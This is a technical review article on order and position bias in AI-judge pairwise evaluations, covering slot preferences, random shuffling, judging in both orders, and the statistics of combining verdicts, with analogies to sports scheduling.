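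After Ogata and colleagues averaged the judge's results across the two orders, it preferred the professional edits only 37.9% of the time, compared with about 57% for human evaluators. Correcting for order therefore did not make the judge's preferences match people's. The human result may also contain an order effect, though, because the evaluators saw the professional edit as Video A and the model's edit as Video B.

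Two studies from the last months of 2026 found position preferences in opposite directions. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges favoured the first response on average, and only 64.8% of their verdicts stayed the same when the responses were swapped. The preference was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged how natural the writing sounded. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a position term to three judges of news summaries, and all three favoured the second summary. The estimates were about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first summary in both orders on only one.

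Even a single model can favour different positions in different studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second response in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it usually preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions.

### The slot next to the article

The layout of the prompt may be part of the explanation. Zarei and colleagues, in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They first had to deal with a bias toward longer summaries. In the original drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. After they had the models revise their summaries to about 10% of the article's length, the longer summary won about 57%.

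Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. In one layout, the article came before the two summaries, next to the first. In the other, it came after them, next to the second.

| Judge | Article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52% | 1% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7% | 26% | 33% |
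| GPT-4o-mini | before | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11% | 12% | 24% |

In seven of the eight rows, more flips went to the slot next to the article, although the difference in the last row was only one percentage point. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Moving the article reversed which slot the other three judges preferred. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, went from overwhelmingly preferring the first slot to clearly preferring the second. A judge that favours the first answer with one prompt may therefore stop doing so when someone rearranges the prompt.

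GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini flipped less when the article came first, while DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped less when the article came last.

Some flips may have little to do with answer order. Zarei and colleagues also compared verdicts from two versions of the prompt, one of which allowed ties. Even among comparisons where a judge picked a winner under both versions, the winner changed in 10% to 24% of cases. A judge this sensitive to wording will probably change its verdict after many harmless changes to a prompt, including a swap. The lopsided splits in the table are therefore stronger evidence of an order effect than the flip rates.

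### Allowing ties and asking for reasons first

Zarei and colleagues tried two ways of making the judges more consistent. The first let the judges answer "Equal". The second, called reflection, had them assess each summary separately in writing, without naming a winner, before comparing the two. The judges used the same assessments for both orders. In the experiment that combined these methods, the judges gave separate verdicts on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency.

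When ties are allowed, a judge can also be inconsistent by picking a winner in one order and answering "Equal" in the other. Zarei and colleagues add these cases to flips to get total disagreement. Using both measures cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% across the eight pairings of judge and layout, compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that used neither. When the article came last, total disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 49.9% to 27.8% for GPT-5-mini.

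The improvement would be smaller for someone who now asks for a single overall verdict. Without either measure, judging by criterion usually produced more disagreement than asking which summary was better overall. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 82.2% by criterion and 45.9% for a forced overall choice. Compared with asking for an overall verdict, the full procedure produced less disagreement in seven of the eight settings, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%. The comparison is imperfect because four verdicts on separate criteria are not the same as one overall verdict.

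Much of the gain also came from judges answering "Equal". Under the combined procedure, they gave that answer in both orders on 51% to 67% of the swap pairs and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. If the summaries are about equally good on a criterion, a tie is the right verdict and better than a choice based on position. But ties leave far fewer usable labels for someone who needs labelled preferences.

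When the judges gave an overall verdict, adding an "Equal" option without the other changes increased total disagreement in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini flipped less often, but it answered "Equal" in only one of the two orders on 26% of pairs, so its total disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Merely mentioning ties in the prompt seems to have strengthened its preference for the first slot.

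Even with both measures in place, the judges' median disagreement was 42.7% for informativeness, compared with 4.0% for fluency. To judge informativeness, a model has to decide which facts matter most, and two summaries of the same length can include quite different facts. Zarei and colleagues did not collect human verdicts, so their results show that the judges became more consistent, but not that they became more accurate.

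### Does order matter only when the answers are close?

A common view is that judges rely on position when they can't distinguish the answers by quality. If so, order effects should occur mostly in close comparisons, where a wrong verdict matters least.

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) tested whether order matters more when the same questions are made harder. Five models chose between a right and a wrong answer to 7,609 questions in Italian. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, order changed the accuracy of four models by about two percentage points or less, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% with the right answer first and 84.6% with it second. Without the passage, Llama's gap grew to 37 points and Gemini 1.5's to 15. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth in bias as exponential, but they can't establish that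 from a few difficulty levels with no numerical scale.

Shi and colleagues' finding about the quality gap agrees with this, but part of the relationship comes from how they measured the gap. They estimated it from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. A judge that is often inconsistent therefore makes any two models look close in quality. For example, if a judge is consistent on 40% of pairs, the measured win rate must fall between 30% and 70%, however different the models are.

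*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model from the same family. Both of its judges named the same overall winner in all ten repeated runs, whichever model came first. The paper concludes that this rules out position bias for that pair, but a judge with position bias could produce the same result. With a quality gap of 2, the judge in the running example prefers the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The better model would win every run in both orders, but the size of its lead would depend heavily on position. The paper does acknowledge that a consistent quality preference could hide an order effect on closer pairs.

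In this claim, "close" has to mean close in the judge's assessment. *FormalRewardBench* compares correct proofs with invalid ones, which are not close in quality but may still look close to the judge. A judge that can't follow the proof has a sensitivity, γ, near zero and is left with its slot preference, however large the real gap. An order effect can therefore decide comparisons in which the wrong verdict is a serious mistake.

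Textual similarity does not identify these cases well. Zarei and colleagues used numerical representations of meaning to measure how alike the summaries in each pair were. Average similarity was 0.876 for pairs on which the judges flipped and 0.868 for the rest, a negligible difference. A second measure, based on sentence structure, gave much the same result. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of each other, and two similar texts can still differ in quality. Zarei and colleagues themselves think the judges fell back on position, since the study's length limits left little else to separate the summaries.

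A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may still be wrong, and the comparison may still be hard. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a dataset with reference verdicts. On pairs where the judges did not flip, they agreed with the reference only 60% to 69% of the time. On pairs where they did, agreement in one order was 47% to 51%, but this is a poor measure of difficulty because when a judge flips, one of its two verdicts must be right and the other wrong.

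A judge's uncertainty does not determine how strongly it favors one position or which position it favors, even if judges fall back on position when they are unsure. For Gemma 3 12B, one of the models that Labruna and colleagues tested, removing the passage reduced accuracy from about 91% to 68%, but the implied β barely changed, from about 0.07 to 0.08. On pairs of longer answers that people had rated for quality, β was about 0.4. When the model had to pick the more persuasive of two Reddit comments, it chose correctly 30.2% of the time if the better comment came first and 82.3% if it came second, so β was about −1.2.

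All five models favoured the second comment on that task, though most had favoured the first answer on the rated pairs. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this preference from online debates, where a strong argument often comes as a reply to a weaker one. A position term measured on one task can therefore have the wrong sign on another.

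## Shuffling the order at random

In randomization, a program draws a random number to decide which answer goes first in each comparison. The draw must not depend on anything about the answers, so that each has a 50% chance of going first regardless of its length, its quality or which model wrote it.

Two equally good answers therefore split their matches evenly on average, whichever slot the judge favours, even if that slot changes from task to task. Shuffling does not require knowing β, which is an advantage because a β measured on one task can have the wrong sign on another.

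Shuffling can't correct other biases, such as a preference for long answers, because a long answer is long in whichever slot it occupies. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation.

### Equal chances, unchanged verdicts

Randomization does not make any single verdict less biased. Bruine de Bruin argued the same about juries, where a random draw gives every contestant an equal chance of a good position but can't reduce the order effect. In the running example, the better answer's expected win rate stays at 69.0% instead of 73.1%, because averaging over the slots pulls it towards 50%.

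*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* adds that a random draw is fair only on average across many competitions, since each competition runs in only one order. The same applies whenever a single AI verdict has consequences. Suppose the best of eight answers has a quality gap of 1 over every rival and must win three knockout matches. With shuffled slots, it wins the tournament 33% of the time, compared with 39% under an unbiased judge. Its chance is 68% if it happens to draw the first slot in all three matches, and 12.5% if it draws the second slot in all three.

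### How far chance can tilt the slots

A fair coin rarely gives an exactly even split. Over 100 comparisons, the number of times an answer comes first has a standard deviation of 5, so 55 first-slot appearances would be unremarkable. In the running example, the win rate differs by 38.1 percentage points between the two slots, so an imbalance of one standard deviation moves the overall win rate by 1.9 points. The total sampling error, which includes this effect, is about 4.6 points. With 10,000 comparisons, the two figures fall to 0.19 and 0.46 points.

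Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, warn that no amount of extra data can eliminate biases such as position bias. More comparisons would not remove the drop from 73.1% to 69.0% or the bias from a fixed order, but they do reduce chance imbalance.

It is also easy to avoid. A researcher can put each answer source first in exactly half the comparisons, choosing which half at random, instead of tossing a coin for each comparison. This reduces the sampling error for 100 comparisons from 4.6 to 4.2 points. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain from applying the same idea to judges, which differ in how harshly they mark. With five judge calls for each question on the MT-Bench test, rotating through five judges produced 27% to 40% less variance than picking a judge at random for each call.

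### Where to spend a second call

If the budget allows two judge calls, we can score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then average the two scores. Assuming the calls are independent, the average for the running pair has a variance of 0.107 when the order is shuffled for each call. Making one call in each order reduces the variance by 17%, to 0.089, because each answer then appears once in each slot.

The advantage grows when the judge is nearly deterministic. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, repeated calls to a Qwen model with the same wording and order. Two calls disagreed about 35% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, but only 0.6% of the time at temperature 0. If the order is chosen at random for each of two calls, both use the same order half the time, and at temperature 0 the second call would then add almost no information.

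The researcher could also use the second call on a new prompt, which helps when comparing two models across many prompts. The running example assumes a quality gap of 1 on every prompt. Suppose instead that one model is better by 3 on half the prompts and worse by 1 on the rest. The average gap is still 1, but the verdict now depends heavily on which prompt the researcher picks.

| Use of the two calls | Variance, gap of 1 on every prompt | Variance, gap of 3 on half and −1 on half |
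|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, shuffled each time | 0.107 | 0.166 |
| Same prompt, once in each order | 0.089 | 0.156 |
| Two prompts, shuffled each time | 0.107 | 0.118 |
| Two prompts, model first on one and second on the other | 0.089 | 0.110 |

Under this model, one shuffled call on a new prompt beats a swap when win rates, averaged over both orders, vary between prompts with a standard deviation greater than half the typical gap between slots. In the right-hand column, that standard deviation is 31 points and half the typical slot gap is 14, so the new prompt is better. In the left-hand column, the prompts don't differ, so the swap is better. The last row does at least as well as any other in both columns, which supports using new prompts with evenly divided slots.

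Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for judges that grade one answer at a time. For a fixed number of calls, the variance is lowest when each call goes to a different question, until the questions run out. The benefit depends on how varied the questions are. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations in which every scenario tests the same skills, the variance between scenarios was 10 to 100 times smaller than on MT-Bench.

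New prompts are not always available, and each one needs two new answers, which for long professional tasks may cost far more than another verdict. A new prompt also doesn't help someone who needs a reliable label for one particular pair. For that purpose, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more repeat calls to the items whose scores vary most. A pairwise version would have to reshuffle the answers for each repeat, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time if the order never changes.

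### Shuffling that fails

The most basic mistake is to shuffle once for the whole dataset. If one coin toss decides which model goes first in every comparison, the expected win rate over all possible tosses is still 69.0%, but any single run will give about 88.1% or about 50%. Collecting 10,000 comparisons won't bring those two figures closer together. A program that resets its random number generator to the same seed before each comparison has the same fault. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for evaluation settings in general, such as the choice of worked examples in a prompt. It found that redrawing the settings for every test item and averaging several runs was about as robust as earlier methods and took less than half the computation.

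A subtler version uses one toss per prompt and shows the resulting order to several judges. Chance imbalance depends on the number of tosses, and 100 prompts with five judges each still involve only 100 tosses. If the judges share a slot preference, the imbalance remains 1.9 points, whereas 500 separate tosses would reduce it to about 0.85.

Many evaluations compare every system with one fixed baseline. Keeping that baseline in the same slot affects some systems more than others. In the running example, always going first adds 23 points for a system that equals the baseline but only 7 for a system that is better by 2. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) ran 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini in both slots, on the same 24 items with four judges. Systems won 8.6 points more often when they came first. The shift had a standard deviation of 7.3 points between systems and reached 25 points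 for one of them, although with so few items some of that spread must be chance. If one paper put its system first and another put its own second, order alone would create an average gap larger than 7.0 points, the median improvement in the 53 published comparisons Anand collected.

Repeating a comparison in a fixed order and taking a majority vote can strengthen the order effect. For two equal answers, the judge in the running example picks the first 73% of the time in a single call, but the majority of three independent calls picks it 82% of the time. When Ogata and colleagues compared their judge's preferences with people's, they always put the professional's video first and took the majority of three calls. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which uses a judge to choose among attempted solutions to visual puzzles, also kept the candidates in a fixed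 order across three judge runs. The paper acknowledges that this could systematically favour some candidates, and suggests shuffling as an improvement.

Order can also unintentionally correlate with some property of the answers. If a script puts the longer answer first, the judge in the running example will prefer the longer of two equally good answers 73.1% of the time, and its labels will appear to show a preference for length. Showing answers in the order a model generated them is safe only if the samples are interchangeable, which they aren't if later samples are revisions of earlier ones or come from a different model.

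Even a mild link between order and quality distorts the results. Liu and colleagues worked out a case where γ = 1, β = 1 and the better answer comes first 40% of the time. A fit that ignores position estimates the judge's sensitivity at only 0.53, compared with about 0.80 when a fair coin decides the order. They also simulated judges with several biases, in data where display order depended on verbosity. A model that adjusted for length, but not for position or for judges' favouritism towards their own model family, identified the best of eight candidates in 12 of 100 runs, about as often as picking at random would.

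Such problems can occur even when each model goes first equally often overall. Suppose two equally good models take turns going first in a dataset that alternates between coding and writing prompts. Model A might then come first on every coding prompt and second on every writing prompt. It would win half of all comparisons, but it would seem to win 73% of the coding ones and 27% of the writing ones. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same danger when judges take turns, and they shuffle the questions before starting the rotation.

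### Keeping a record of the order

Shuffling is much less useful for later analysis if nobody records the order used in each comparison. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes sample code that correctly randomizes the order for each comparison and translates the winning slot back into the winning answer, but the verdict it returns does not include the order. Someone who later suspects a slot preference could not estimate it from those verdicts. A preference dataset that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer has the same problem.

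Liu and colleagues therefore keep the two answers in the order the judge saw them and record whether the first won, the second won or the judge called a tie. The record should also include the judge's exact version and the prompt template, since moving an article from before the answers to after them can reverse a judge's preference for the first or second position. It should include a prompt identifier too, because verdicts on the same prompt tend to be similar. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, 95% confidence intervals that treated such verdicts as independent contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time.

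Anand also logged a timestamp and an identifier for every response, which revealed that the service passing requests to the judges had been saving replies. For 99.8% of the repeated judgments, it initially returned a copy of an earlier reply. Without the identifiers, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

If the order of each pair was recorded, shuffled data can also be used to check the judge for position bias. An unbiased judge should pick the first slot about half the time, however much the answers differ in quality. But a biased judge can also produce an even split if it favours the first slot on some questions and the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to even, yet the paper reports a significant position bias on 24 of the individual questions. A lopsided result on one question may also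 mean that one answer was better, so swap pairs are needed to distinguish position bias from a difference in quality.

### Which evaluations shuffle

Anand's audit of recent papers found that only 15.9% of those comparing systems with an AI judge reported controlling the order of the answers. The true share among pairwise evaluations is probably higher, because some of the papers had judges score answers one at a time, which leaves no order to control, and others may have shuffled the answers without mentioning it.

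GDPval-AA and *FinTrace* both shuffle the order of responses. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) draws a new order for every judge call. Its judges rank responses from five models, so without an order effect each position should hold the top-ranked response 20% of the time. Over 15,000 rankings, the share ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% across positions. This effect is small but too large to be chance.

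Other recent evaluations call the judge a second time instead of shuffling the order. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models propose hypotheses, judges every match twice, with the order swapped the second time, and averages the two verdicts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also uses both orders when it asks a judge which of two correct solutions came from the more capable model.

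## Judging every pair in both orders

Judging every pair in both orders is a form of counterbalancing. Each answer appears once in each position, so the positions are balanced within every pair, whereas shuffling balances them only on average over many comparisons.

### What sports schedules balance

A swap pair judges the same two outputs in both orders, so each output gets the favoured slot once. The evaluator doesn't need to know how large the slot's advantage is, just as the organisers of a league don't need to measure home advantage if every two teams play once at each ground.

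Giving each side the same number of turns is not always enough to remove an order effect. If colours strictly alternate in a chess match, the player who has White first still has an advantage. *A comparison of penalty shootout designs in soccer* (Csató, 2020) describes a remedy used in the world chess championship. From 2006, players in twelve-game matches swapped the pattern halfway through, so that one had White in games 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12 and the other in games 2, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11. Each set of numbers adds up to 39, so on average the players have White equally early as well as equally often.

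Four penalty kicks are enough to do the same. Under the ABBA order, also used for serving in tennis tiebreaks, team A takes kicks 1 and 4 and team B takes kicks 2 and 3. Both pairs add up to 5, so pressure that rises by the same amount with every kick affects the teams equally. The Thue-Morse sequence extends the pattern by repeatedly adding a copy with the teams exchanged, so AB becomes ABBA, which becomes ABBABAAB. Team A now takes kicks 1, 4, 6 and 7, and team B takes kicks 2, 3, 5 and 8. These sets have the same sum (18) and the same sum of squares (102), so they also balance pressure that grows with the square of the kick number.

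Csató and Petróczy (2022), in *Fairness in penalty shootouts*, calculated how well such orders would work if players scored three quarters of their penalties, but only two thirds when their team was behind. The first of two equal teams would win 57.14% of shootouts under the usual order, 51.24% under ABBA and 50.66% under the eight-kick pattern. Pipke's large sample gives little reason to expect a figure as high as 57.14% in practice. The two alternatives don't bring the figure all the way down to 50%, partly because the pressure in this model depends on the score and not on the number of the kick. Football's rule-makers dropped ABBA for lack of support, mainly because they considered it complex.

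Two calls per pair are enough for an AI judge that handles each comparison in a separate call. The longer patterns would matter only if a judge worked through many comparisons in one conversation.

Sport also combines paired results in more than one way. Suppose a team wins 3–0 at home and loses 1–0 away. A league counts points, so the two matches leave the teams level. A two-leg knockout tie adds up the goals, so the first team goes through 3–1. AI evaluators must similarly choose how to combine the two judgments of each pair, and that choice determines how much bias remains.

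### How to combine the two verdicts

In the running example, the better answer wins 88.1% of the time when it is shown first and 50% when it is shown second. These rates correspond to log-odds of 2 and 0, and the true log-odds are 1.

One rule averages the win probabilities from the two orders. The mean of 88.1% and 50% is 69.0%, or log-odds of 0.80. If the judge gives only verdicts, the researcher can score a win in both orders as 1, a loss in both as 0 and a flip as one half. The expected score is then the same average, even if the two verdicts are not independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method, in which the researcher accepts the verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise records a tie.

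Shuffling also gives 0.80. The second call makes the estimate less noisy, but averaging probabilities leaves the same residual bias.

A second rule averages the log-odds. The answer's log-odds are γx + β in the first slot and γx − β in the second, so the position terms cancel:

[(γx + β) + (γx − β)] / 2 = γx

In the running example, the average of 2 and 0 is 1. The average is exact at every quality gap and for every β, provided position adds the same constant to the log-odds in both orders. The judge must also supply a probability, because a verdict alone has no log-odds to average.

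A third rule keeps only the pairs in which the judge picks the same answer twice. If the two verdicts are independent for a given quality gap, we can multiply their probabilities. The better answer wins twice in 0.881 × 0.5 = 44.0% of swap pairs, and the worse answer wins twice in 0.119 × 0.5 = 6.0%. The other half are flips, which this rule discards. Among the remaining pairs, the better answer wins at odds of 7.4 to 1, or log-odds of 2.

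The general result follows from the fact that independent odds multiply, so their logarithms add:

(γx + β) + (γx − β) = 2γx

The position term cancels here too, but the quality gap doubles, and it would double even without position bias. An unbiased judge that prefers the better answer 73.1% of the time would appear to prefer it 88.1% of the time after the same filtering, because two agreeing verdicts are stronger evidence than one.

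The table applies the rules to the same judge at other quality gaps.

| True log-odds | Average the probabilities | Average the log-odds | Keep agreeing pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 4 | 71% |
| 3 | 2.61 | 3 | 6 | 87% |

None of the rules creates a false lead between two equally good answers. They differ only in how large they make a real lead, so anyone who records a flip as a tie also needs to decide how to handle the ties. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.80, while dropping the ties doubles it to 2.

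Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds pick the same winner for a single pair. Both favor an answer exactly when its probability of winning in one order is higher than the other answer's probability in the reverse order. The choice of method matters when someone uses the size of the preference, for example to fit model scores.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, average log-probabilities in a system that reads a model's choice directly from the probabilities of the option labels. On a two-option task, detecting attempts to inject instructions into a prompt, reversing the options changed 18.0% of answers before averaging over both orders and none after. Averaging guarantees the second result whether or not position adds a constant, because the system reads the same two orders whichever one the user wrote down. Tasks with 20 options offer a better test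 of that assumption. Zhang and colleagues rotated the list until every option had occupied every position, which would remove the order effect completely if each position added a constant. Reversing the list still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on another, so the assumption is only an approximation there.

### When the two verdicts are not independent

The doubling depends on independence, which is doubtful for a judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt. For such a judge, the probabilities in the model mostly describe variation from one pair of answers to the next, and little of the randomness comes from the call itself.

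In the extreme case, the judge has one fixed impression of each pair, and position moves that impression by a fixed amount. In the running example, the better answer then wins from the first slot whenever it wins from the second, so it wins twice in 50% of pairs. The worse answer wins twice in the 11.9% of pairs where the better answer loses even from the first slot. Filtering now keeps 62% of the pairs, with log-odds of 1.43 instead of 2. Averaging the probabilities still gives log-odds of 0.80.

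Real judges probably fall between these cases. If verdicts were independent, the ratio of flips favouring the first slot to flips favouring the second would be e^(2β). *BayesJudge* estimated β at −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, which implies about three second-slot flips for every first-slot flip. The actual counts were 273 and 27, or ten to one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's flips were also more lopsided than its β of −0.11 implies, at 68 to 38. Dependence between the verdicts would produce this pattern, but so would a statistical method that pulls estimates of β towards zero.

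Halving the log-odds from the agreeing pairs therefore doesn't reliably undo the exaggeration. It gives the correct value of 1 when the verdicts are independent but 0.72 in the extreme case, which is worse than averaging probabilities.

Filtering also wastes judge calls. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three judges each compared answers in both orders. A judge's two verdicts differed for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. Someone using the Llama model would pay for two calls per pair and discard about three quarters of the results, including most of the close comparisons.

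### Why averaging probabilities shrinks the gap

The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat towards both ends. When an unbiased judge compares two nearly equal answers, its log-odds fall on the steep part, where a small difference in quality changes the probability most. A slot preference shifts the log-odds towards the flat top of the curve in one order and towards the flat bottom in the other. Averaging the two probabilities gives a result near one half, but that average changes less with a difference in quality than an unbiased judge's probability would.

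Liu and colleagues derive the size of the loss. The average probability that the judge prefers an answer with quality gap x is

m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ). At x = 0, both terms therefore have the slope γσ(β)[1 − σ(β)], and so does their average. Since D, the net first-slot preference, is σ(β) − [1 − σ(β)], we have σ(β) = (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(β) = (1 − D)/2, so the slope of m is

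γ(1 − D²)/4

To convert this to a slope in log-odds, we divide by m(1 − m). Equal answers have an average probability of one half, so this is ¼, and the result is

γ(1 − D²)

When two outputs are nearly equal in quality, averaging thus multiplies the judge's sensitivity by 1 − D². In the running example, D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. The proportional loss is smaller for larger quality gaps, with a factor of 0.80 at a gap of 1 and 0.87 at a gap of 3. For this judge, the loss never exceeds 0.43 in log-odds.

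D² is the share of the variation in verdicts on equal answers that comes from order. The larger D² is, the less the judge's averaged verdicts respond to quality. This is an example of what statisticians call non-collapsibility, which occurs whenever an analysis averages a logistic curve over a factor it leaves out, even if that factor is perfectly balanced.

The loss is small for a mild slot preference and severe for a strong one. The next table applies the formula to position terms from *BayesJudge* and from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, which estimated them for judges of factual answers.

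| Judge | Position term β | Sensitivity left after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.35 | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | +1.08 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 32% |

The running example, with β = 1, is therefore realistic for a small judge, and not the worst case.

Balancing the order still helps a great deal. It replaces the false lead of β from a fixed order with shrinkage, which is about β²/4 when β is small. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 halves the false lead but cuts the shrinkage from 21% to 6%. At β = 0.1, the shrinkage is 0.25%.

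In Liu and colleagues' proof for full rankings, balance likewise removes the first-order error, which is proportional to the position terms, but not the second-order error, which depends on the squares and products of those terms.

### How much sensitivity real judges lose

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on verdicts from 18 judges on 990 questions. They used 594 questions to estimate the judges' position terms and the scores of the models that wrote the answers. On another 198, they estimated each judge's sensitivity with and without a position term. If the formula is right, the estimate without the term divided by the estimate with it should be about 1 − D².

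For the fifteen judges with usable ratios, the correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 3% higher than predicted. For Llama-4-Scout, which strongly favoured the second slot, sensitivity was 0.36 without the position term and 0.67 with it. The three judges without usable ratios had the strongest preferences, with D at or above 0.9, so the test does not cover the most extreme cases.

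The correlation is weak evidence that position adds a constant, because much of the agreement follows from algebra. Both fits have to reproduce the same observed link between quality and verdicts. Adding a position term flattens the curve in the second fit by a factor of about 1 − D² near equal quality, so the estimated sensitivity has to rise by the same factor to compensate, even if the estimated position term is wrong. The test does show that the gaps in these data are small enough for the approximation to work. Liu and colleagues' finding that a position term improves predictions of unseen verdicts is better evidence that position adds a constant.

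They also measured the effect of judging in both orders, using pairs that the same judge had seen each way round. After averaging, the median judge kept 93% of the sensitivity it had in a fit with a position term, while Gemma-3n-E4B kept 71% and Llama-4-Scout 54%. For a pair with true log-odds of 1, the implied win rate would be about 72% instead of 73% with the median judge, and 63% with Llama-4-Scout.

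Averaging the probabilities is therefore good enough for most judges, but it works poorly for a few, and no rule can help when a judge's verdicts hardly depend on what the answers say. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on these swapped pairs, so averaging scores nearly all its comparisons as ties and filtering removes nearly all of them.

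### Rankings survive better than gaps

The better item still comes out ahead when the gap shrinks, so enough comparisons can rank the items correctly even if the judge flips most of the time. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare 200 school texts for readability, and 200 student essays for quality, in both orders. Gemma 3 4B picked the same text twice in only 22% of the readability comparisons, and when it flipped, it always chose the text shown first. GPT-5.4-nano picked the same text twice in 78%. Yet the two models' rankings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

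Brocai and Becker explain this by where the flips occur. They used human ratings to measure the gap between two texts. This avoids a problem in Shi and colleagues' study, which estimated the gap from the same verdicts it was testing. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. A flip on a close pair counts as a tie, which is nearly the right result. Across the judges and tasks, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking quality far better (a correlation of 0.90) than overall consistency did (0.56, not statistically significant).

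In their results, GPT-5.4-mini's slot preference also reversed between tasks. Its flips favoured the first slot 97% of the time on readability but only 3% of the time on essays. Swapping, like shuffling, works whichever slot the model prefers.

The argument is weaker for evaluations that focus on close pairs. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that these pairs will matter more as judges improve and on leaderboards where the best models perform almost equally well. Shrinkage is also uneven, which causes problems when fitting scores to the averaged verdicts. *DIAL* points out that order-averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. With Claude Haiku 4.5's position term, averaging gives 0.35 for each of these gaps but 0.85 for A against C, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would require 0.70. Averaged log-odds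 add up correctly. If the verdicts are independent, so do the log-odds from agreeing pairs, though on a scale twice as large.

When judges have different slot preferences, averaging also shrinks the sensitivity of some more than others, so a judge with a strong slot preference can look as though it can't tell good answers from bad. Someone who drops or down-weights judges with low sensitivity may then remove one that was merely biased.

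### What the second call buys

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and the improvement in accuracy can be small. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight showed a position bias, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. On 439 pairs, averaging each model's probabilities over both orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Only the largest gain, for Tev1, was clearly distinguishable from chance.

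Averaging the verdicts from both orders can raise accuracy by at most half the flip rate. It can change the result only when the two verdicts disagree, and in those pairs one verdict is right, so a single call in random order is already correct half the time. Tev1 flipped on 25% of pairs, so it could gain at most 12.5 points. A gain of 3.8 points means that the average chose correctly in about 65% of the flipped pairs.

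Lukassen and colleagues say that averaging removes position bias by construction. It does remove the favouritism towards a slot, but the shrinkage remains in any score built from the averaged probabilities.

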